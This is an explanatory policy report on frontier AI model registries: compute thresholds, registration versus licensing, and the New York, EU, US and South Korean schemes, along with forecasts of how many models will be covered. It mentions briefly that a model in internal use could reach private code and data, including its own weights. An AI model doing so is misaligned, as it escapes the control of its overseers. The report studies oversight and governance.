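# Frontier Model Registries as a Government Monitoring Instrument

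## What a frontier model registry is and why governments want one

A frontier model registry is a record in which a public authority lists the most advanced AI models, the training runs that produce them or the companies that build them. The law requires developers to supply the entries and keep them current. Such records are new. China announced its first filing rules for algorithms in 2021. The United States ordered developers to report their largest training projects in 2023, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union requires developers to report their most capable models. New York State opened a registry of developers in November 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Engineers also use "model registry" to mean a company's private database of its own model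 versions, which is a separate matter, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a 2024 survey of these rules.

### Frontier models, training runs and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It gains its abilities through training rather than from code written line by line. The developer chooses a design for a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During the training run, a program adjusts those weights as the network processes huge quantities of text, images and other data. The run occupies thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. The developer can then copy the resulting weights, refine them with further training, use them inside the company or offer them to customers.

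Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call it one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, other things equal, but concede that it is only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. It appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

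The 2023 US order required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations if it ran continuously at full capacity. Real clusters perform well below their theoretical maximum, so the same computation would probably take several weeks.

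### What a government can see from outside

Part of this activity is hard to hide. A large training run needs a data centre full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and Sastry and colleagues note that public information usually gives a rough idea of which companies have the most computing power. Satellite images can add to this, but most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so an image of the building is weak evidence of AI development. Much AI development also happens on chips that the developer rents remotely from a cloud company, in which case the building's owner and the model's developer are different firms.

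A cloud company can learn more about a customer's computing than satellite images show. It bills by the chip-hour, so it can tell whether a customer has used enough computing power to train a frontier model. It may also be able to tell training from running a finished model, since a cluster that answers users' queries needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. The company has more trouble telling what the customer is training, because each chip handles only a stream of very low-level instructions, and inspecting the work more closely could expose trade secrets and personal data. An outsider with excellent information might therefore conclude that a company had spent two months on a very large run, and still not know whether the resulting model could write malicious software or help design a pathogen.

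Before the 2023 order, according to Sastry and colleagues, the US government "typically became aware of new advanced models only after their public announcement", and only the companies knew the details of their training runs and of the measures that protected them. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, made the same complaint that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose. Neither statement rests on a count of cases, but the people making them were well placed to know, since several of Sastry's co-authors worked at OpenAI and Hadfield had advised the company since 2018.

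The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers and the public still know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially systems that companies use internally and have not released. This lack of information can lead to laws that overlook the technology they need to cover. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models.

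Calls for governments to monitor AI more closely predate these laws. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that officials track research papers, benchmark scores and the behaviour of products on the market, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal property. A registry goes further because it can cover models still in training, which may not yet appear in any of those sources. Registries rely on laws that require companies to disclose this information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists such requirements as one way a regulator might obtain it, alongside voluntary disclosure and audits.

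### Registration and its neighbours

Several other legal duties also produce information about AI models, and people often run them together with registration.

Registration requires developers to enter themselves or their models in the registry. By itself, it does not let the authority refuse them. New York requires each large frontier developer to file a statement of its names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. A frontier developer is large if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

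Notification is a duty to tell the authority that a specified event has happened or will happen. Under the revoked US order, a company had to tell the federal government if it planned to train a model above the compute threshold. A registry can consist of accumulated notifications, so this report treats the US and EU schemes as registries even though their texts refer to reporting and notifying.

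Licensing makes an activity unlawful until the authority approves it. Hadfield and colleagues give the example of a hospital, which needs a licence to admit patients. Some writers have proposed requiring a licence to use very large amounts of computing power for AI. Sastry and colleagues record the objections that licences could shut out competitors, concentrate power, and tempt the regulated companies to capture the regulator.

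Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. New York requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. An example is the theft of a model's weights that results in injury or death.

Published safety reports are written for the public, and officials see them at the same time as everyone else. The same New York law requires a developer to post a transparency report on its website on or before the day it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

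The distinction between registration and licensing causes the most trouble. The disclosure section of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), creates a registration requirement, though its wording resembles a licensing rule. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But it gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, with no order to stop work.

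Other industries use registration and licensing side by side. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register every substance they manufacture or import above one tonne a year, but requires special authorisation only for substances of high concern. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) cite REACH as a precedent in *AI Model Registries*, and want an AI registry with no licensing requirement. Hadfield and colleagues also start with registration alone, but describe it as a foundation for licensing if policymakers later see a need. Someone who opposes licensing could reasonably find that possibility less reassuring than the registration-only start.

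### What a registry could add to monitoring

The most obvious benefit of a complete registry is that a government would know which companies are training frontier models and how many such models exist. This is a modest gain, but the sources above suggest that officials in 2023 could not have produced this information with any confidence.

A registry also gives the government someone to call. When a business incorporates, it names an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and McKernon and colleagues use this as their basic example of what registration does. New York asks for three contacts, who must receive inquiries from the state's office and other government bodies. In an emergency, these contacts may be more useful than a long technical file, and naming them places almost no burden on the developer.

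A registry can also show change over time. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. If developers filed training compute and test results in a standard form, an authority could track the growth of both. McKernon and colleagues expect such records to improve forecasts with the help of scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. However, compute figures alone would mislead, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, and models could keep improving even if compute did not increase.

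Warning before release is the most important benefit of a registry, but also the least certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, without government visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. To prevent this, a filing would have to arrive early and also reveal something about the model's abilities, which is difficult because the developer itself knows little about them until training is well advanced. The 2023 US order required companies to give notice of planned training and to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But it did not oblige companies to run any safety tests, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) observes. A company could therefore have given months of notice that a very large model was coming and had no information to report about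 what it could do. Even thorough testing would leave doubt, since *The Closing Window* acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

### Four things to register

Registries differ first in the unit they record. Four units are or have been in use, and each has a representative regime.

| Unit | Regime | What triggers the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Service | China's filing of algorithms and generative AI services | Offering the service to the public |
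| Model | The EU's notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP |
| Training run | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked | Planned or ongoing training above 10^26 operations |
| Developer | New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, as a large frontier developer |

Whether a registry lists services, models or training runs determines what the authority can count. Hundreds of services may run on one model, so the authority can learn little about the frontier even from a long list of services. A list of models omits failed and unfinished training runs. A list of training runs would catch a project earliest, but a run is hard to define when a developer keeps training the same model in stages.

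Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI rules in general should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or their uses. This approach is practical for a registry because there are few such companies, and each stays on the list whether or not it has released its latest model. However, a registry of companies gives the government less detail. New York's statute requires a disclosure statement to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models, although the office may ask for more.

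### Four tests

Four things determine whether any of these designs lets a government learn about new capabilities early, and the later sections test each regime against them.

**Coverage** is the share of relevant models and developers that the rules reach in practice. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes how dangerous models could stay hidden from a government. A model could fall below the compute threshold, so its developer has no duty to report it. It could be above the threshold, but its developer might report badly or not at all. It could also be outside the jurisdiction but still available to local users through a virtual private network.

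**Timing** is when in a model's life the authority learns of it, which could be anywhere from the planning of a training run to the day of public release. Sastry and colleagues warn that some risks may be more severe during internal use before release, because the model could more easily reach private code and data, including its own weights.

**Access** concerns who may read the filings. A detailed registry would be a prime target for commercial and foreign spies, and an official who leaves the regulator for a competing firm could take valuable knowledge with them. But keeping the filings secret would prevent outside experts from correcting or using them.

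Developers supply the information about themselves in a registry, so its value depends on whether anyone checks the entries, what happens to a company that files late or falsely, and whether the authority employs people who can understand a filing and have the power to act on it.

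## What the main proposals would have developers register

In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that each national government set up an office to keep a registry of large generative models, require developers to file with it, and ban unregistered models. The registry would cover models above a threshold of size and capability, which they set slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow the government to start without a new act of Congress.

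Developers above the threshold would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry, in confidence. The company would keep the model and its data files, so the government would not hold the assets a spy would most want, but officials would have only a description of the model and could not run it. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, with de-registration as the minimum.

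Finally, governments would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. The ban would cover buyers as well as developers, so buyers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration before signing a contract. Hadfield and colleagues also expected the duty to separate companies willing to follow a light rule from those that evade it and so deserve a closer look. That seems optimistic, since evaders would not appear in the registry and officials would have to find them by other means.

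### A ban that works almost like a licence

Under this scheme, every customer has to stop using a model once the office removes it from the registry. The government can therefore take a model off the market, which is the main power of a licensing authority.

Full licensing would use the power on different grounds. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 licensing proposal, would have a regulator authorise a large training run before it starts. During the run, the regulator and the company would draw up the requirements for lawful deployment and the experiments to test them, and the regulator would certify the model only if it passed. Hadfield and colleagues would have the office judge the disclosure rather than the model. A developer could report that its model writes working malware, and nothing in the proposal would cause it to lose its registration.

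The word "inadequate" is the weak point because an official could use it to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more detail about known capabilities. The company could not sell the model until the official was satisfied. A statute could prevent such delays by treating a complete filing as registered on receipt.

Regulators in other fields also often fail to distinguish registration clearly from licensing, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. One of their examples is the US law on lobbyists for foreign governments and other foreign principals, who must register within ten days of agreeing to act. They class the law as registration, although it bans lobbyists from starting work without registering and carries criminal penalties.

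The 2023 proposal is less clear about timing. It is meant to show governments who is training the most advanced models, but the ban applies only when someone deploys or uses one. The proposal sets no earlier deadline for filing, so a company that had not filed would not be in breach halfway through a training run.

### The fuller design of 2024

McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed design the following year. Hadfield was one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated, so the design is best read as a second version of the same proposal.

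They give the registry four purposes. It should let officials monitor what frontier models can do and help them find the models to which a law applies, including existing laws on export controls and biological weapons. It should let legislators write rules for a particular class of model, such as those with biological abilities, instead of for AI in general. It should also build expertise, because civil servants who have to read technical filings will learn to judge them. For this last reason, the authors want the government to run the registry itself with little outsourcing, and they point to the failures that followed when the US aviation regulator relied on Boeing to certify parts of its own work.

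A model would qualify for registration if it exceeded any one of several thresholds for compute, training data or size. The compute threshold would be lower for models in high-risk fields such as biology. The developer would then file eleven kinds of information about the model. Parameters are the adjustable values in a model, including its weights, and tokens are the small units, such as words or parts of words, that developers use to count training data.

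| Field | What the developer files | Why officials would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Legal name, address, emergency contact; name, status and release date of each version | To reach the responsible party after an incident |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether outsiders can get the weights, training data or source code | Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to 10%, and the average number active in use | A rough guide to capability |
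| Training compute | All operations used, including later training, accurate to 10% | A rough guide to capability that developers can measure easily |
| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to 5%; types of data, chosen from a list | A further guide to capability; some types, such as genetic data, point to high-risk fields |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, any external memory, kinds of input and output | To interpret the size and compute figures |
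| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters; name of any cloud provider | A guide to capability that does not give away locations |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and source code | A thief could misuse or copy the model |
| Evaluations | Types, methods and results of the tests the developer has run, including red-teaming | Direct evidence of capabilities and dangers |
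| Uses | A few plain sentences on main purposes and on major other uses found in development | To judge where harm might arise |
| Monitoring after release | Safety indicators, the levels that trigger a response, and the response itself | Real use brings out behaviour that laboratory tests miss |

McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to name the sources of their training data or its copyright status, because companies guard this information closely and a fight over it could delay the whole registry. Developers would also not have to give the locations of data centres, because that could help a saboteur. They should describe the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough to rebuild it. McKernon and colleagues concede that officials would find such a description hard to verify and that developers might keep it vague.

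Most of these fields record how large a model is and who is responsible for it. Only the evaluations, the list of uses and, later, the monitoring plan bear directly on what the model can do. The authors chose not to require any particular test because they considered the science of evaluation too immature in 2024, so they ask only for the results of tests the developer has chosen to run. Evaluation results are the most valuable field for a government that wants to learn about new capabilities early, but their content is the least guaranteed, because a company that tested little could comply fully, as it could under the 2023 US order.

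### When to file, and when to file again

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to file before giving the public access to a model. They considered an earlier deadline but rejected it for now. Developers cannot report test results or the compute used in fine-tuning until that work is done, and many experimental models never reach the public, so early filing would produce many unreliable entries for models that nobody outside the company will use.

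The precedents they cite support earlier registration. US regulators require drug companies to register a new drug before clinical trials start and pesticide makers to register before manufacturing, and they review nuclear plants from the design phase onwards. The authors conclude from these examples that registration should come before a product can harm the public. They accept that an AI model could do harm before release, for example if testers lost control of it or someone stole its weights. They say that governments should eventually see into development too, but they chose a later date to fit what governments could manage in 2024.

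*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. If developers had to register models only at release, a model could spend months helping to build its successor before being registered. The paper proposes that developers disclose the capabilities of these internal models, how the company uses them, what safety measures apply and who governs their use. The framework is intended for both public documents and the private periodic reports that new laws require, so it would suit a registry well.

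A registry also needs a rule for changes to a model after the first filing. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI first described it, with sizes spanning three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 at least fifty models went under the name. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family under its most capable members. A new version would need a complete filing only if it exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin (they suggest 20%) in size, compute, training data or a test of dangerous capabilities. For any other version, the developer would only have to register the name.

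This rule saves a good deal of paperwork but leaves a gap. A developer could release versions that are each 19% larger than the last, doubling the model's size in four releases while registering only a new name each time. Under the proposal, developers would also update every entry twice a year, which would reveal the growth, but perhaps six months late.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. Over two years it would fall six- to eightfold, so they would make developers start a new family after two years regardless of the figures. The test of dangerous capabilities would be a better trigger than any of these, but McKernon and colleagues say that no reliable test existed when they wrote.

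### Enforcement and the burden on developers

McKernon and colleagues admit that a leak from their registry could give trade secrets to competitors or training techniques to people who would use them carelessly. Frequent and detailed filings could also slow companies down and overwhelm the officials who read them. Developers have good reasons not to register, since filing takes time and may invite further regulation, so a registry without penalties could end up inaccurate or useless.

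Their main answer to the last problem is to require businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered, much as banks must check their clients' identity. A public search page would show only whether a model was registered, and the developer would receive a digital certificate to display. Businesses that failed to check and developers that failed to file would pay fines, with the developers' fines preferably set as a percentage of annual turnover. The proponents expect this to work best between companies. A phone maker or search engine that was itself liable would insist on a guarantee from the developer, so the government would need fewer inspectors.

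To limit the burden, they would collect only information clearly linked to one of the four purposes, and as far as possible only what the developer already has. They also want countries to align their forms or recognise each other's registrations, so that a company selling in several countries would not have to prepare a different file for each. They rejected quarterly reports, which the US Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024, because they thought these would put constant pressure on companies and provide little extra safety information.

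### Registering companies instead of models

The reasons that Ball and Ramakrishnan give for regulating large developers apply directly to a model registry.

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from a newer kind of reinforcement learning and from using more computing power while answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold that California legislators had proposed that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that later frontier models will probably pass any fixed threshold, but so will many ordinary models.

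Compute is also hard to define. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier point, and a law would have to settle whether the repeated work counts twice. It would have to settle how to count compute when developers use one model to produce training data for another, and whether a company must register a model trained below the threshold if its more efficient design was discovered by a registered model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to answer these questions differently, and companies to choose whichever reading keeps a model just below the threshold.

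A "new model" is also hard to define, because developers can create models by fine-tuning or combining old ones, or by connecting them to other software. A strict definition would require a filing for every small change, while a loose one could miss a dangerous change. The 20% rule of McKernon and colleagues is one attempt at a compromise, but the example of the 19% steps suggests that it could still miss dangerous changes.

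Finally, some risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign state steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs individually.

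They would therefore apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research in a year, for example $1 billion. A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier.

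A registry that held only company names would omit most of the information the 2024 design collects. Officials could not count models or track the growth of compute. Customers could check a developer but not its product. Accident reports would also be harder to use because, as Guha and colleagues point out, registered system names let officials tell whether two reports concern the same system. A small firm with a specialised biological model, which McKernon and colleagues try to cover with their lower threshold, would not appear at all.

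Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying", and the tests it has used to look for them. Between these reports, it might also disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. They offer this only as an illustration. Such reporting would cover models in training and in internal use, which the 2024 model registry does not. For early warning, a list of companies with this reporting duty looks better than a list of models that begins at public release. Adding the model names and compute figures from the 2024 design would supply much of the information that a list of companies alone lacks.

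### Registering AI agents

Recent proposals extend registration to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as making purchases or signing up for services. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes one registry for frontier models and another for autonomous agents. She also wants private companies to develop and supply regulatory services.

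*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-tier scheme that the legal scholar Kevin Werbach modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an AI agent a unique identifier and make it visible to the legal system. For full registration, the agent would also need a bond, money set aside against possible claims, and a contract on how to resolve disputes.

These registries are mainly useful for tracing harm to a responsible person after the event, and a long list of agents may reveal little about the few models that run them. "Model deployment cards", an idea from a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety hosted in August 2026, come closer to monitoring. As proposed in an article in the newsletter AI Frontiers, the cards would report how agents behave once people are using them. They could show officials abilities that testing missed, though only after release.

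### The objection that registration leads to licensing

Guha and colleagues make the fullest case against registration. They note that legislators tend to bundle it with harsher tools. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that included licensing and required developers of advanced models to register with an independent oversight body. Guha and colleagues argue that demanding requirements of this kind would concentrate AI development in large organisations. They also worry about open models, because much of what the public knows about large models comes from researchers and open-source developers. A registry that slowed their work could leave the government knowing less than before.

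Some supporters of stricter rules describe the same path with approval. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with a duty to notify the government of planned training runs. He suggests that this could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment before each run and, eventually, a requirement that the regulator approve the run.

McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They argue that licensing works in industries with mature safety standards, which AI lacked, so a licence would impose rules whose effects nobody understood. A registry would supply evidence on whether stricter rules are necessary, and Hadfield and colleagues allow that disclosure and auditing may be enough. But the 2024 design also lists what a registry could later support, including licences, compulsory off-switches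 and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. An opponent of licensing can accept that McKernon and colleagues are sincere and still object, because later governments will decide how to use the registry. In the one US precedent, the president revoked the federal reporting duty before it had grown into anything stricter. This shows that such duties don't always lead to stricter rules, though a single case decided by a change of president is weak evidence.

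The reply to concerns about small developers is stronger. Belfield points out that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, that they do one only once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what the run does. This holds only while the registration threshold stays near the frontier. In 2023, Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If even a small proportion had to register, the filings could overwhelm the office. A trigger based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would spare small firms more reliably than a fixed compute figure.

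Developers of open-weight models have more reason to worry. McKernon and colleagues want to record openness partly because they expect these models to face stricter rules, and they consider the EU's lighter treatment of open models increasingly dangerous. De-registration, the penalty in the 2023 proposal, would also work badly for open models. The developer of a closed model can cut off its customers the same day, but copies of an open model would keep running on other people's computers, and every business using one would be breaking the law.

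## Who has to register: compute, revenue and capability thresholds

The rule for who must file affects both the burden on small developers and the number of dangerous models an authority sees. The EU, the United States, South Korea, New York and California have all based that rule on training compute. New York and California add a revenue test, so that the heaviest duties fall on large companies.

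### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in detail for using compute as the registration trigger. Developers have to budget for a training run, so they can estimate its compute before it starts, and they can easily calculate the total afterward. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold also spares small firms without a separate exemption.

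Scaling laws link training compute to capability. A model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows, and lower error tends to bring better performance on both useful and dangerous tasks. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter for which models a regulator should look at, and would base the safety measures required of developers on evaluations.

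A company that registers unnecessarily only has to fill in a form, but officials may never hear of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This is a reason to set the threshold for registration lower than the threshold for expensive safety work. The EU cannot easily do so because its 10^25 FLOP threshold triggers evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity duties as well as notification.

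### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model of the usual design, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active per token, which in some models is only part of the total, and D is the number of training tokens. When the network makes a prediction about a token, each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per active parameter.

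The estimate works well on models whose details are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues put its training data at about 16 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 listed by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI training.

For a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% below the 10^26 line. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards good answers. If this stage uses a tenth as much compute as the initial training, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the line.

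Whether this developer has a frontier model depends on which training compute the law counts. New York's definitions, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which puts the model over the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, which puts it under. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) finds the 2023 US order unclear on this point. It recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because general performance gains become statistically significant at about that level. This rule would also leave the model under the threshold. In the EU the choice makes no difference, because pre-training alone puts the model at almost ten times the threshold.

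Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for leaving later training out of the compute total. Scaling laws describe pre-training, other companies often do the fine-tuning and repeat it many times, and in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The last reason is weaker now. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could scale up the newer kind of reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 1% addition would grow to match pre-training in eight months, although Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much beyond a year.

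Counting training done after pre-training makes the compute total more accurate, but the total still does not measure capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as using five to twenty times as much training compute. If a later stage uses 1% of the run's compute but has the same effect as making the run ten times larger, including that stage hardly changes the figure a regulator sees.

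New York's wording also affects when a company becomes a frontier developer. The term covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used "or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company that plans both stages of the hypothetical run is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. A company that plans only pre-training, and decides on reinforcement learning four months later, becomes one when it decides. Officials would find it hard to prove what a company had originally planned.

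A second way to estimate compute is from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 of these chips about 21 weeks at full speed, or about a year at 40% of full speed. A cloud company can make this estimate from its own billing records, without knowing the model's design or training data.

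### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Status | Compute trigger | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, including later training | The Commission can also designate a model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Registration only if group revenue exceeded $500 million |
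| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Heaviest duties only if group revenue exceeded $500 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | In force since January 22, 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | Risk criteria in a draft safety notice |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for the fine-tuning |
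| McKernon and colleagues | Proposal of 2024 | At least 10^26 FLOP; at least 10^23 in high-risk fields | At least 10^14 training tokens, or at least 10^12 active parameters |

Any one of the triggers in McKernon and colleagues' proposal is enough to require registration, and they chose the general values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. The formula shows that the triggers overlap a good deal. A model trained on 10^14 tokens already passes 10^26 FLOP if it has more than about 170 billion active parameters, so the token trigger adds only models smaller than that. Similarly, the parameter trigger adds only very large models trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens.

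The lower threshold for high-risk fields adds more models. The US order set it at 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological data, because a specialised model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the usual compute. McKernon and colleagues extend it to nuclear and chemical technology, cybersecurity and autonomous replication. They also apply it to any model that has demonstrably made it easier to enter one of these fields, which could now include many general-purpose models that write code well. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. An authority that read the cybersecurity clause broadly would have hundreds of entries, most of them for models well behind the frontier.

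In South Korea, the AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026, along with the decree that implements it, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In its notice on the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of systems above this threshold may have to carry out a risk management plan throughout the system's life and report on it to the ministry. The scheme therefore creates a reporting duty but is not yet a registry like New York's.

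South Korea may not use compute alone to decide which models are covered. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combines the compute threshold with risk-based criteria. If a system has to meet both, the Korean rule covers fewer models than New York's compute test, and an operator could argue that its very large model poses little risk. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted but promised to suspend fines temporarily. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, had earlier criticised the compute threshold as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and called for oversight based on how systems perform.

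### How many models will pass the line

An authority's choice of threshold affects its future workload, because more models will exceed a fixed threshold as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. The ranges below are 90% intervals, with the median in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, and the last counts only the models released that year.

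| Models | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 32–64 (45) | 51–119 (77) | 103–306 (165) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 3–11 (7) | 12–38 (24) | 45–148 (81) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 7–25 (14) | 6–29 (15) | 7–35 (15) |

Kumar and Manning start by estimating how much computing power the world will use for AI. They assume it will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of 3.4 from one source and 6.3 from the historical record, with the lower figure given three times the weight. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

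Kumar and Manning next divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest run of a year takes between 5% and 50% of the total. In past data, each tenfold size class received roughly ten times as much compute as the class below it. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of all training compute. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern will continue, fill each size class with simulated models until its share of compute runs out, and count the models above each threshold. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times to get the ranges.

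Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the forecast's range, but this is limited support because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. The result for 2024, which they left out of the fit, is better evidence. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 at the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, their estimate used the recorded size of that year's largest run.

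Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch AI believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. Both the 33 and the combined 55 fall within the forecast for the end of that year. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The forecast for the end of the year was 3 to 11. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. That is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both projections rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

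A regulator should expect a different number of filings from the numbers in the forecast. Some models never reach the European market, which reduces filings there. But a company that substantially modifies another developer's model may have its own duties, which could add filings, and neither projection counts modified versions separately. New York's registry lists companies rather than models, so it could stay short even if each company has a dozen frontier models.

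Simple registration looks manageable even under the high forecasts. If 165 models each required the two updates a year that McKernon and colleagues propose, the office would receive 330 filings annually. A small technical staff could read these but could not evaluate 165 models in any depth.

### How capable models stay below the line

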